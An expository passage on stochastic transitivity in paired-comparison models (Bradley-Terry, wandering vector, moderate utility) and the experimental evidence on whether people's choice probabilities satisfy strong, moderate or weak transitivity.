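Bradley-Terry and Case V both imply the strong condition. In each model, p(a,b) = F(u(a) − u(b)), where F is an increasing function with F(0) = 1/2. If p(a,b) and p(b,c) are both at least 1/2, then u(a) − u(b) and u(b) − u(c) are both at least 0. Their sum, u(a) − u(c), is then at least as large as each of them, so p(a,c) is at least as large as both p(a,b) and p(b,c).

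Strong transitivity still holds if p(a,b) is any other function of the two scores that rises with u(a) and falls with u(b), a condition psychologists call simple scalability. This is because if a scores higher than b, a is more likely than b to be chosen over c. Amos Tversky and Edward Russo proved in 1969 that the converse also holds, so any choice probabilities that satisfy strong transitivity fit some model with one score per option.

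The three chatbot answers have p(A,B) = 0.527, p(B,C) = 0.841 and p(A,C) = 0.624. Strong transitivity fails, because 0.624 is below 0.841. Moderate transitivity only requires p(A,C) to be at least 0.527, so it holds. A Bradley-Terry model that matched the first two probabilities would predict 0.855 for p(A,C).

### The bicycle and the pony

The best-known argument against strong transitivity is a story credited to the statistician L. J. Savage. A child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shop owner brings out a second bicycle, identical to the first except for a bell, but the child still cannot decide between it and the pony. Between the two bicycles, the child immediately chooses the one with the bell. The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen had made the same point in 1958 about bundles of goods. In Carroll and De Soete's version, a traveller who is indifferent between holidays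 in Hawaii and Acapulco would always take Hawaii plus a dollar over Hawaii alone.

Suppose a child chooses a bicycle over a pony half the time, and the same bicycle with a bell over the plain one every time. Strong transitivity then requires the child to choose the bicycle with a bell over the pony every time too, even if the bell is worth almost nothing. Giving the bell a tiny fixed utility would keep the choice against the pony close to even, but the child would then also choose almost evenly between the two bicycles, because the same difference in utility determines both choices.

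The wandering vector model avoids the dilemma. Give each present two coordinates, one for its accessories and one for how much it resembles a pony. The plain bicycle is at (0, 0), the bicycle with a bell at (0.1, 0) and the pony at (0, 5). The child's centroid vector is (3, 0) and Σ is the identity, so the child nearly always likes accessories but has no stable view on ponies. The formula gives:

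| Pair | Difference in mean utility | Distance | Probability of choosing the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle with bell and plain bicycle | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.999 |
| Plain bicycle and pony | 0 | 5 | 0.500 |
| Bicycle with bell and pony | 0.3 | 5.001 | 0.524 |

The bell adds 0.3 to the bicycle's mean utility in both comparisons. The two bicycles differ only in the bell, so the bell determines the choice between them. When the bicycle with the bell is compared with the pony, the weight on ponies varies so much from trial to trial that the bell has little effect on the choice.

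This explanation needs at least two attributes. With only one, the pure wandering vector model predicts that the option with the higher mean utility is chosen with the same probability in every pair, so strong transitivity holds trivially. Carroll and De Soete accept the strong condition for options that differ in a single respect, such as sums of money or grades of beef. They reject the weak condition as too permissive, because it would allow someone to choose a over b and b over c 99% of the time but a over c only 51% of the time, which is hard to imagine in most realistic settings. They conclude that a realistic model should guarantee moderate but not strong transitivity.

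### Utility difference divided by distance

In 1976 the psychologist Henry Halff proposed a general form for such models, now called the moderate utility model:

p(a,b) = F( [u(a) − u(b)] / d(a,b) ).

Here u gives each option a fixed utility, F is an increasing function with F(−x) = 1 − F(x), and d(a,b) measures how different the options are. The measure d must be a distance in the mathematical sense, so it is positive for any two different options, is the same in both directions, and satisfies the triangle inequality, d(a,c) ≤ d(a,b) + d(b,c), meaning a detour through b is never shorter than going directly from a to c.

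The wandering vector model has this form, where u is mean utility and F is Φ. The distance d is the straight-line distance between options after a change of coordinates that turns Σ into the identity. The model keeps this form when independent errors are added to the options, because the denominator is then the standard deviation of the difference between two random utilities, which also satisfies the triangle inequality. Case V is the special case in which every pair of options is equally far apart.

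Halff used the triangle inequality to show that every model of this form is moderately transitive. Suppose that p(a,b) and p(b,c) are at least 1/2, and let r be the smaller of the two ratios [u(a) − u(b)]/d(a,b) and [u(b) − u(c)]/d(b,c). Each utility difference is at least r times the corresponding distance, so

u(a) − u(c) ≥ r·[d(a,b) + d(b,c)] ≥ r·d(a,c).

Dividing by d(a,c) shows that the ratio for a and c is at least r. Since F is increasing, p(a,c) is at least the smaller of p(a,b) and p(b,c). For the chatbot answers, the two ratios are 0.067 and 1, and the ratio for A and C is 0.316.

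He and Natenzon (2024), in *Moderate Utility*, proved the converse. If the choice probabilities for a finite set of options are moderately transitive, some u, d and F reproduce them exactly, so moderate transitivity is both necessary and sufficient. Their version of the condition is slightly stricter than the usual one because it requires p(a,c) to exceed the smaller of p(a,b) and p(b,c) unless all three are equal, but no finite dataset could reveal the difference.

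The proof builds the utilities and distances directly. Applied to the chatbot answers, it starts by numbering them from the bottom of the majority ranking, which gives A a utility of 3, B a utility of 2 and C a utility of 1. The distance between two answers is their utility difference times a multiplier, and less decisive choices get larger multipliers. For three options, the multipliers are 8, 9 and 10:

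| Pair | Choice probability | Utility difference | Multiplier | Distance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 0.841 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 1/8 |
| A and C | 0.624 | 2 | 9 | 18 | 1/9 |
| A and B | 0.527 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1/10 |

The ratios have the same order as the probabilities, so an increasing F can turn the ratios into the probabilities. The distances just satisfy the triangle inequality, since 18 = 8 + 10. If p(A,C) were only 0.51, the choice between A and C would be the least decisive and would get the multiplier 10. The distance from A to C would then be 20, but the distances from A to B and from B to C would add up to only 17, which violates the triangle inequality. Moderate transitivity is exactly the condition that prevents this.

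The utilities and distances in the table differ from those of the wandering vector model, although the probabilities are the same. But any moderate utility model that fits these probabilities must put A further from C than B is. A's utility advantage over C is at least as large as B's, so only a greater distance can make the choice between A and C less reliable than the choice between B and C. For the same reason, the child's choices imply that the bicycle with a bell is closer to the plain bicycle than to the pony.

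Halff's formula can reproduce any weakly transitive probabilities if d need not satisfy the triangle inequality, as He and Natenzon show. In 1959 Duncan Luce proved that, when no choice probability is zero, the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly when p(a,b)·p(b,c)·p(c,a) equals p(a,c)·p(c,b)·p(b,a) for any three options. This product rule means that three independent choices, one from each pair, are as likely to form a cycle in one direction as in the other.

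| Condition | Equivalent model | p(a,c) if p(a,b) = 0.6 and p(b,c) = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Product rule | Bradley-Terry | Exactly 0.857 |
| Strong transitivity | Any model with one score per option | At least 0.8 |
| Moderate transitivity | Utility difference divided by a distance | At least 0.6 |
| Weak transitivity | The same, without the triangle inequality | At least 0.5 |

### Other models with the same pattern

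A violation of strong transitivity is evidence against fixed utilities, but not specifically for the wandering vector, because Tversky's elimination-by-aspects model also allows such violations. In that model, each option is a set of features. A person choosing between two options ignores the features they share, picks one of the remaining features at random in proportion to their weights, and chooses the option that has it. Suppose the features found only in bicycles have a total weight of 10, those found only in ponies have the same total, and the bell has a weight of 0.5. The child always chooses the bicycle with a bell over the plain one, because the bell is the only difference, but chooses it over the pony with probability 10.5/20.5, or 0.512. The distance between two options in this model is the total weight of the features that only one of them has.

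The wandering ideal point model also has Halff's form, with the adjusted utility u* in place of mean utility. De Soete and colleagues showed that, unlike earlier models that combined ideal points with random choice, it implies only moderate transitivity. Its choices can still be strongly transitive, as they are when the average ideal point is at (1, 0) and the person chooses B over C with probability 0.726, C over A with probability 0.897 and B over A with probability 0.932. Strong transitivity fails when the average ideal point is at (100, 0) and the standard deviation is 100. The model with a fixed ideal point and independent errors is always strongly transitive, for the same reason as Case V.

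### How much moderate transitivity rules out

He and Natenzon measure how much moderate transitivity excludes by counting the possible orderings of the choice probabilities. Suppose the majority prefers option 1 to option 2 and both to option 3, and no two probabilities are equal. The probabilities p(1,2), p(2,3) and p(1,3) can then be ranked in six ways. Weak transitivity allows all six. Moderate transitivity excludes the two in which p(1,3) is lowest, leaving four, or 2/3 of the total. Strong transitivity allows only the two in which p(1,3) is highest.

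Four options form six pairs, which can be ordered in 720 ways, and moderate transitivity allows less than a quarter of those orders. With five options, it allows less than 1/17 of more than 3.6 million orders. This share tends to zero as the number of options grows. The share of moderately transitive orders that are also strongly transitive tends to zero too, so with many options moderate transitivity allows far more orders than strong transitivity does.

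These shares count every order equally, including many that no real person is likely to produce, and they only concern how the probabilities rank. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) gives a less favourable result on estimating the probabilities themselves. Under strong transitivity, the best method's error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n as the number of options n grows, but no method can achieve meaningful accuracy under moderate transitivity alone.

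For example, suppose that ten good answers tie with one another, ten bad answers tie with one another, and every good answer beats every bad one more than half the time. Moderate transitivity allows each of the 100 choice probabilities between a good and a bad answer to take any value above one half, so someone who knows 99 of them still knows only that the last is above one half. Under strong transitivity, two answers that tie must do equally well against any third, so all 100 probabilities are the same.

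The wandering vector model is much more restrictive than moderate transitivity, because its distances come from the options' attributes. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Random Choice and Differentiation*, worked out exactly which conditions characterise its formula when the options are points in a space and F can be any suitable increasing function. Besides moderate transitivity, there are three:

- Continuity means that small changes to the options do not make the choice probability jump.
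- Linearity means that moving both options the same fraction of the way towards any third point leaves the choice probability unchanged.
- Balance concerns two options that tie with each other but do not do equally well against a third. If both move an equal distance towards their midpoint, the one that did better must still do better.

Suppose a new answer D at (1, 0) is as accurate as A but has a neutral tone. D and A tie because they have the same mean utility. D beats C with probability 0.841, as B does, while A beats C with probability 0.624. If D becomes warmer, at (1, 0.75), and A becomes less warm, at (1, 2.25), their probabilities of beating C become 0.788 and 0.658. D still beats C more often than A does, as balance requires.

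Linearity is the least believable of these conditions because it implies that people choose a tiny improvement as reliably as a large one. A wandering vector model with option errors violates linearity but remains moderately transitive.

The same paper separates the difference between two options into a vertical part, on which people agree as much as possible, and a horizontal part, which divides them evenly. A and C differ by 1 unit vertically (accuracy) and 3 horizontally (warmth). The choice becomes more reliable as the vertical part grows and less reliable as the horizontal part grows. This resolves an old ambiguity about whether people find it easier or harder to choose between options that are further apart.

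### Why a normal vector cannot produce cycles

Shifting weights can make a choice less reliable, but if they are normally distributed, the option with the higher mean utility is always chosen more than half the time. In the formula p(a,b) = Φ(m/s), the standard deviation s is positive, so the probability is above one half exactly when m, the difference in mean utility, is positive. Because mean utilities are ordinary numbers, choices cannot form a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each more than half the time. This holds for any covariance matrix and with option errors, and also for wandering ideal points if u* replaces mean utility.

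The normal distribution matters here only because it is symmetric. If every deviation from the centroid is as likely as its opposite, the weights favour the option with the higher mean utility on at least half of the trials. This rules out cycles, which an asymmetric distribution can produce.

Suppose that three answers differ in accuracy, warmth and brevity:

| Answer | Accuracy | Warmth | Brevity |
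|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 2 |

On each trial, the person cares about only one attribute, which is equally likely to be accuracy, warmth or brevity. When accuracy matters, the person ranks the answers P, Q, R from best to worst. When warmth matters, the ranking is Q, R, P, and when brevity matters, it is R, P, Q. P therefore beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P, each on two trials out of three. The person's ranking is consistent on every trial, but the majority choices form a cycle, which violates even weak transitivity.

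This is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory, with three moods of one person in place of three groups of voters. All three answers have the same mean utility, so a normally distributed vector with the same mean and covariances would give every pair a probability of one half. The choice probabilities stay almost exactly at 2/3 even if every weight varies normally around its value in each mood, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

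The cycle cannot be stronger than this for all three pairs at once. On a single trial, at most two of the statements "P beats Q", "Q beats R" and "R beats P" can be true, so their probabilities add up to at most 2.

Cycles can also arise without shared weights. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, use four dice invented by the statistician Bradley Efron. Die A has four 4s and two 0s, die B has only 3s, die C has two 6s and four 2s, and die D has three 5s and three 1s. The dice roll independently, yet A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each with probability 2/3. A beats B although its average roll is lower (2.67 against 3), so majority choice need not follow mean utility when the utilities have distributions of different shapes. Makhijani and Ugander also prove that such cycles cannot occur when the errors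 are independent and have the same distribution for every option. The difference between two of these errors is symmetric around zero, so the option with the higher score is always more likely to be chosen.

A mixture of rankings can also break strong transitivity without creating a cycle. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, gives an example with snacks in which KitKat beats M&M's with probability 0.84, M&M's beat fruit snacks with probability 0.58, and KitKat beats fruit snacks with probability 0.61. A population in which everyone has a fixed ranking can produce these numbers:

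| Ranking | Share of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks | 58% |
| Fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's | 3% |

Nobody in this population finds any comparison difficult or changes their mind. Most people prefer KitKat to M&M's, including many who would rather have fruit snacks than either.

Researchers disagree about whether a cycle in one person's choice probabilities is irrational. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) recommends abandoning weak stochastic transitivity as a test of transitive preferences, because someone whose ranking is always transitive but sometimes changes can fail it. The paper instead supports a model in which choice probabilities come from a distribution over rankings. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, object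 that having a consistent ranking at every moment is not enough for rationality. They imagine a politician who tosses a coin to decide whether to take a Republican or a socialist line on the same issues. A random utility model fits the politician's choices perfectly, but most people would call them inconsistent.

A cycle in choice probabilities does not prove that a person ever held intransitive preferences, because their preferences could be transitive at every moment and still change from one moment to the next.

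### Two overlapping families

Random utility models impose one restriction on any three options. If a beats b on 90% of draws and b beats c on 90%, both happen on at least 80% of draws, and a beats c on all of those. In general, p(a,c) is at least p(a,b) + p(b,c) − 1. This bound is weaker than moderate transitivity, which requires p(a,c) to be at least 0.9 here. Si gives the example p(a,b) = p(b,c) = 0.9 and p(a,c) = 0.6, which is weakly transitive but which no mixture of people with fixed utilities can produce. The bound rules out this pattern for every random utility model, including any with wandering weights.

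The wandering vector model with normal weights is both a random utility model and a moderate utility model. The Condorcet mixture is a random utility model, but because it violates weak transitivity, it cannot be a moderate utility model. He and Natenzon also give an example of the reverse, adapted from a 1983 paper by Fernando de Souza. It has six options and satisfies moderate transitivity. In one version of it, eight of the choice probabilities are:

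| Pairs | Probability that the first option wins |
|---|---|
| 1 and 3, 1 and 6, 2 and 3, 2 and 5, 4 and 5, 4 and 6 | 1 |
| 1 and 5, 2 and 6 | 0.53 |

Option 3 also beats option 4 with probability 0.51. Suppose that these choices came from a ranking drawn afresh on each trial. Then no two of the events "3 beats 4", "6 beats 2" and "5 beats 1" could occur on the same draw. If 3 ranks above 4, then 2 ranks above 6, because the certain choices put 2 above 3 and 4 above 6. By the same reasoning, 1 ranks above 5. The first event therefore rules out the other two. Those two also rule each other out, because 2 always beats 5 and 1 always beats 6. If both occurred, 6 would rank above 2, 2 above 5, 5 above 1 and 1 above 6, and no ranking can contain such a cycle.

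Three mutually exclusive events cannot have probabilities that add up to more than 1. Here the probabilities are 0.51, 0.47 and 0.47, which add up to 1.45, so no random vector of weights can produce these choices, whatever its distribution.

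## Do people's choices show these patterns?

Experimenters have found violations of strong transitivity in choices between rectangles, lotteries, celebrities and snacks. The wandering vector model allows such violations, unlike models with fixed utilities. But almost all of this evidence pools the choices of many people, and pooling people with different but stable preferences can produce the same pattern.

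### Similar and dissimilar options

The best-known demonstration works like the choice between two bicycles and a pony. In 1969 Tversky and Russo showed pairs of rectangles to prison inmates in Michigan and asked which had the larger area. According to He and Natenzon, two of the rectangles had equal areas but different shapes, and inmates choosing between them picked each half the time. A third was slightly larger and similar in shape to one of those two. Inmates chose it over the rectangle of similar shape 85% of the time, but over the rectangle of different shape only 67% of the time.

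If each rectangle had one fixed score, the two rectangles of equal area would score the same, so the larger one would beat both equally often. The moderate utility model can explain the gap between the two win rates by the larger rectangle's distance from each. If F is the normal distribution function, the larger rectangle must be about 2.4 times as far from the rectangle of different shape as from the one of similar shape.

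Choices between lotteries show a similar result. *A Range-Normalization Model of Context-Dependent Choice* (Soltani, De Martino and Camerer, 2012) reports an experiment with 22 male students at Caltech, one of whom was dropped for choosing erratically. Each student first made 160 choices between a safer lottery, with a 70% chance of about $20, and a riskier one, with a 30% chance of a prize between $30 and $80. The researchers used these choices to estimate how large the riskier prize had to be for that student to like both lotteries equally. They then added decoys, which were lotteries with odds and prizes close to those of one of the original two. Some decoys were better than that lottery in both odds and prize, and others were worse in both.

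He and Natenzon report choice rates for two of these decoys. The students chose the decoy that improved on the safe lottery 95% of the time when it was paired with that lottery, but only 78% of the time when it was paired with the risky one. They chose the decoy that was worse than the safe lottery 4% of the time when it was paired with that lottery, but 33% of the time when it was paired with the risky one.

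The two decoys together are stronger evidence against a fixed-utility model than either alone, because no single set of scores fits the results for both. Despite the tailoring, most students in the second part of the experiment did not choose the safe and risky lotteries equally often, so a fixed-utility model could explain the better decoy's results by giving the risky lottery a higher score than the safe one. The worse decoy's results require the opposite order, since students chose the safe lottery over that decoy 96% of the time and the risky lottery over it only 67% of the time.

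Students saw three lotteries for eight seconds, then one disappeared and they had two seconds to choose between the other two. The choices involving a decoy come from trials that Soltani and colleagues included only to stop students from guessing which lottery would disappear, and left out of their analysis. The missing lottery may also have affected the choice, since the experiment's main finding was that a lottery gains appeal when students have just seen a clearly worse one and loses appeal when they have just seen a clearly better one. If this happened on the decoy trials too, it raised the 78% and lowered the 33%, making the violations look smaller than they were.

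He and Natenzon also found the pattern in female túngara frogs, which choose mates by their calls. Researchers recorded hundreds of the frogs' choices between three calls that differed in speed and attractiveness. The table shows the frog results with those from the other experiments, with the options labelled so that a is at least as popular as b, and b at least as popular as c.

| Options a, b, c | p(a,b) | p(b,c) | p(a,c) | Minimum under strong transitivity |
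|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger rectangle, similar shape, different shape | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Better decoy, safe lottery, risky lottery | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Risky lottery, safe lottery, worse decoy | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Three frog calls | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.84 |

All four rows satisfy moderate transitivity. A 1992 review by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which He and Natenzon cite, found the same pattern in the wider literature, where strong transitivity often fails but the moderate and weak conditions usually hold.

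### The nine celebrities

To find out what should replace fixed scores, researchers have to fit the rival models to the same choices. Carroll and De Soete fitted them to data published in 1971 by David Rumelhart and James Greeno, who had asked 234 undergraduates which of two celebrities they would rather interview for 15 minutes. The nine celebrities were three politicians (Charles de Gaulle, Lyndon Johnson and Harold Wilson), three film stars (Brigitte Bardot, Sophia Loren and Elizabeth Taylor) and three athletes (A. J. Foyt, Johnny Unitas and Carl Yastrzemski). Each student judged all 36 pairs.

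Case V fitted poorly, as expected, since Rumelhart and Greeno had already found violations of strong transitivity in these data. The two-dimensional wandering ideal point model fitted better than all the others, including the wandering vector model. Letting the ideal point vary more in some directions than in others did not significantly improve the fit.

The model placed the celebrities on a map using only the students' choices. Politicians lay on one side and entertainers on the other, and a second dimension separated the film stars from the athletes. Since all the film stars were women and all the athletes were men, that dimension could just as well represent gender. The average ideal point was closest to Lyndon Johnson.

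This result counts against the vector model's assumption that, on any one trial, more of an attribute is always better or always worse. The poor fit of Case V still supports what the vector and ideal point models share, dividing a difference in utility by a distance. The vector model could at best have matched the ideal point model, because it is a limiting case of that model. Celebrities also suit a vector model poorly, since few people want an interviewee to be as political as possible. The result might not carry over to attributes such as accuracy, where more usually is better.

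The data also can't show that any student wavered. Carroll and De Soete treated the 234 students as repetitions of a single person because, they explain, people remember what they said about well-known figures and try to be consistent, so asking one person repeatedly would not give independent answers. But if each student had a permanent ideal point, and these points varied between students in the same way that the model's ideal point varies between trials, the choice probabilities would be exactly the same. Only the totals are available. The students' individual answers could have helped, because someone with a permanent ideal point ranks all nine celebrities consistently and never chooses A over B, B over C and C over A.

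### Complexity or disagreement?

Economists have recently used violations of strong transitivity to measure complexity, meaning how hard two options are to compare. Si argues that the violations may come from disagreement between people instead, and tests this on data from an experiment in which 31 people each chose once from each of the 136 possible pairs of 17 snacks. The table gives the share of the 680 possible sets of three snacks that violate each condition when the choices are pooled. The last column gives the approximate share if every choice had been a coin toss.

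| Condition | Violations in the pooled choices | Violations if all choices were coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Strong transitivity | 41.8% | 75% |
| Moderate transitivity | 10.7% | 50% |
| Weak transitivity | 4.0% | 25% |

Some of these violations are probably due to chance. With 31 people, the standard error of a choice share can be as large as nine percentage points. In one cycle, M&M's beat fruit snacks, fruit snacks beat Reese's, and Reese's beat M&M's, each by 18 votes to 13. Flipping a fair coin 31 times would often produce a margin at least that wide.

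Si then found that a mixture of people with fixed utilities could have produced the pooled choices for every set of three, four or five snacks, including the sets with cycles. A separate task supports this explanation. Participants said ten times whether they preferred each snack to a 3 Musketeers bar. For both fruit snacks and M&M's, 26 of the 31 participants gave the same answer about that snack all ten times. Of those 26, nine preferred fruit snacks to the bar and the bar to M&M's, while six preferred M&M's to the bar and the bar to fruit snacks.

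Si also examined a much larger set of judgements about images. Participants saw two distorted versions of a picture and chose the one closer to the original. The experiment had 40 original pictures, 4,800 comparisons and 40 responses to each comparison. Its designers had given every distorted image a single similarity score and fitted the scores with a logistic function, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The pooled responses violated strong transitivity, but Si found that differences between people could account for this too.

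Si also shows that, with five options or fewer, a mixture of people with fixed utilities can reproduce any choice probabilities that a mixture of people with moderate utilities can. Pooled choices among so few options therefore cannot show that people have moderate utilities rather than fixed ones. This applies to every row of the table of rectangles, lotteries and frogs. The inmates might have included some who consistently overestimated tall rectangles and others who overestimated wide ones. The two groups would agree about two rectangles of similar shape but disagree about two of different shapes. Students who firmly favoured the risky lottery would choose it even over an improved version of the safe one, and those who firmly favoured the safe lottery would choose even a slightly worse version of it over the risky one.

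### Cycles in one person's choices

Researchers have to study each person separately to rule out disagreement between people. Most who have done this looked for cycles, which violate weak transitivity and would therefore count against both fixed utilities and a normally distributed wandering vector.

In 1969 Tversky reported cycles in choices between five gambles. From the first gamble to the last, the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 and the prize fell, both in equal steps. Tversky screened 18 volunteers, selected eight who seemed prone to cycles, and had each choose 20 times between each pair of gambles. One explanation was that people ignore small differences in odds and take the larger prize, but choose the better odds when the difference is large. Someone who ignores differences of up to 3/24 prefers each gamble to the next one, but the last gamble to the first.

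If the coordinates are the stated odds and prizes, the pure wandering vector model instead predicts that the person will favour the larger prize equally often in every pair. The odds and prizes change in equal steps, so all five gambles lie on a straight line and the difference between any two has the same direction. Adding option errors would bring choices between neighbouring gambles closer to even, but could not reverse the preference.

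Chance alone can make a person's choices look cyclic. Suppose a person chooses a over b in 14 of 20 trials, b over c in 14 and c over a in 12. The evidence for a cycle is only as strong as the evidence for its weakest preference, here c over a, and a fair coin lands heads at least 12 times in 20 about a quarter of the time. If a person likes three options equally, their majority choices have about a 25% chance of forming a cycle, however often the experimenter repeats the questions.

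A likelihood-ratio test deals with this by comparing the choice probabilities that fit the data best with the best-fitting probabilities that satisfy transitivity. A large gap in fit is evidence against transitivity. The standard chi-square tables do not apply, because the best transitive fit often lies on the boundary of what transitivity allows. The correct reference distribution is a mixture of chi-square distributions, with weights that depend on the shape of that boundary. When Iverson and Falmagne applied a correct test to Tversky's data in 1985, only one participant's violation of weak transitivity was significant.

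In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober test whether people's choices could come from a mixture of rankings. They reject weak transitivity as a criterion because someone whose ranking changes from trial to trial can violate it. For up to five options, choices fit a mixture of rankings exactly when every three options satisfy the random utility bound, p(a,c) ≥ p(a,b) + p(b,c) − 1. Six of Tversky's eight participants violated this bound, but the violation was statistically significant for only one of them.

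Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student made 20 choices for every pair in three sets of gambles, with unrelated gambles in between to make earlier answers harder to remember. Only two of the 54 sets of choices broke the bound significantly, both from the same student. The number of violations was a poor guide to whether they were significant. One of Tversky's participants broke the bound in six places, but by so little that chance could easily explain it.

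In a simulation, the test detected 76.6% of 1,000 randomly chosen departures from the bound. But a person can satisfy the bound and still choose in cycles, like the person who cares about only one of accuracy, warmth or brevity on each trial. The results are therefore better evidence for changing preferences in general than for a normally distributed vector, which cannot produce cycles.

Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2020), in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, defend Tversky's conclusion. They returned to weak transitivity as the criterion and reanalysed Tversky's data and several replications, including the one by Regenwetter and colleagues. A model in which people compare gambles one attribute at a time described most participants well, and many of them violated weak transitivity in the way the model predicted. *Risky decision making*, by contrast, reports that recent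 replications did not reproduce Tversky's pattern. Part of the disagreement is about which criterion to use. If Ranyard and colleagues are right that many participants violated weak transitivity, neither fixed utilities nor normally distributed weights can describe those participants, although an asymmetric distribution of weights might.

Both sides analyse how often a person chose each option, and these frequencies can hide intransitive preferences. Suppose someone prefers a to b, b to c and c to a on half of all days, and has the reverse preferences on the other days. Each option is then chosen half the time against each of the others, so the frequencies pass every test of transitivity although the person's preferences are never transitive. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of intransitive preferences might explain their data.

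Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, questions another assumption, that people draw a new preference at random for every choice. The wandering vector model assumes the same about weights. If a person's weights drift slowly instead, choices made close together will tend to agree, so 20 answers will contain less information than 20 independent ones. A test that treats them as independent can then find significant violations where there are none.

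### Individual tests beyond gambles

*(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* applied such tests to the moral choices of 28 people, one person at a time. It compared three explanations of why a person's answers varied:

- The person has one fixed ranking and makes errors, but still chooses the preferred option more often than not.
- The person has one fixed ranking and rarely makes errors.
- The person's ranking changes, but is transitive at every moment.

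All 28 people's choices were consistent with the first and third explanations. The second performed poorly, so these people's moral choices varied too much to be explained by occasional slips. A Bayesian comparison, which weighs how well each model fits against the range of choices it allows, favoured changing rankings. Brain injury may make preferences less stable without making them intransitive. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applied the test by Regenwetter and colleagues to people with damage to a part of the brain involved in valuing options, with 15 choices per pair.

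Consistency with a model is weak evidence for it when the test assumes that the model is true. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead assumes that weak transitivity fails unless the data show otherwise. With 20 choices per pair, its 5% threshold (which strictly applies to large samples) requires the top option of any three to beat the bottom one at least 15 times, however large the other two majorities are. Many people would not choose that consistently between gambles they like almost equally.

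Researchers who assume fixed scores seldom test this assumption. Singh and Davidov write in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) that violations are common and can substantially change the rankings. They propose tests that detect cyclical patterns better than the classical methods, including some for datasets in which people have compared only a few of the possible pairs.

The studies of individuals don't settle the choice between Bradley-Terry and the wandering vector model, because both models satisfy weak transitivity and the random utility bound. These studies found that one person's choices can vary a good deal, and that clear evidence of cycles in one person is rare and disputed. The models differ over strong transitivity, where the evidence comes from groups, which choose more consistently between similar options than between dissimilar ones. To have an 80% chance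 of detecting a difference as large as the one between 85% and 67% in one person, an experimenter would need about 90 choices per pair, compared with the 20 that Tversky collected.

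## How is the model fitted, and what can comparisons alone determine?

Researchers fit the wandering vector model by searching for the coordinates, centroid vector and covariance matrix that make the recorded choices most probable. This is harder than fitting a Bradley-Terry model, and some of these quantities stay unknown no matter how many comparisons people make.

### Maximum likelihood

Suppose a person faces each pair of n options several times and draws new weights on every trial. Let N(a,b) be the number of times the pair a and b appears, and k(a,b) the number of times the person chooses a. Since the trials are independent, k(a,b) has a binomial distribution. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability of all the choices) is

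log L = Σ [ k(a,b) · log p(a,b) + (N(a,b) − k(a,b)) · log(1 − p(a,b)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs. If the person chooses a in 14 of 20 trials, the pair contributes −12.2 when p(a,b) is 0.7 and −13.9 when it is 0.5. With a separate probability for every pair, the best fit would simply be the observed shares. The wandering vector model has to produce all n(n−1)/2 probabilities from one set of coordinates and one centroid, so its best fit is a compromise between the pairs.

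No formula gives the best values directly, so a program starts from a guess and improves it in steps. DeSarbo and colleagues used a conjugate gradient method for their related model with fixed ideal points. At each step, this method computes how the log-likelihood changes with each unknown, then combines those slopes with the previous step's direction to choose the next one, which reduces zigzagging. It stops when no small change improves the fit.

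The starting guess matters because the likelihood can have several peaks, and the program climbs the nearest one. DeSarbo and colleagues offered several ways to generate starting values and let users supply their own. One sensible start is to space the options along the centroid by their Case V scores and scatter them at random in the other directions. Researchers can repeat the search from many starts and keep the result with the highest likelihood.

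The number of attributes is often unknown too. A researcher can fit the model with one, two and three dimensions and check whether each added dimension improves the fit enough to keep it. The likelihood ratio test compares twice the gain in log-likelihood with a chi-square distribution that has one degree of freedom per extra parameter. For the nine celebrities, a third dimension adds seven parameters to the vector model, so the gain must exceed about 7.03 at the 5% level. Under Akaike's information criterion, the gain must exceed 7. Under the Bayesian information criterion, whose penalty grows with the sample size, it must exceed about 31.6 if we count all 8,424 choices as independent.

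The chi-square threshold is only a rough guide here, because the standard theory behind the test assumes that every parameter affects the likelihood. If the options really differ in just two attributes, they all have the same coordinate on the third, so the average weight on that attribute has no effect on any choice.

### Counting parameters

With R attributes, n options have nR coordinates. The centroid adds R more unknowns if Σ is the identity. But several changes leave every choice probability the same:

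- Moving all the options by the same amount does not affect the differences between them. This removes R parameters.
- Rotating the options and the centroid together preserves all lengths and angles. This removes R(R−1)/2 parameters.
- Multiplying all the coordinates by the same positive number changes the numerator and denominator of the formula equally. This removes one parameter.

That leaves nR − R(R−1)/2 − 1 free parameters, which the table compares with the number of probabilities that an experimenter can observe.

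| Options | Observable probabilities | Free parameters, two attributes | Free parameters, three attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| 6 | 15 | 10 | 14 |
| 9 | 36 | 16 | 23 |

A good fit is little evidence for the model when it has at least as many parameters as there are probabilities to fit. A serious test therefore needs at least five options for the two-attribute version and at least six for the three-attribute version. With only three options, the two-attribute version can match any probabilities that satisfy He and Natenzon's slightly stricter form of moderate transitivity.

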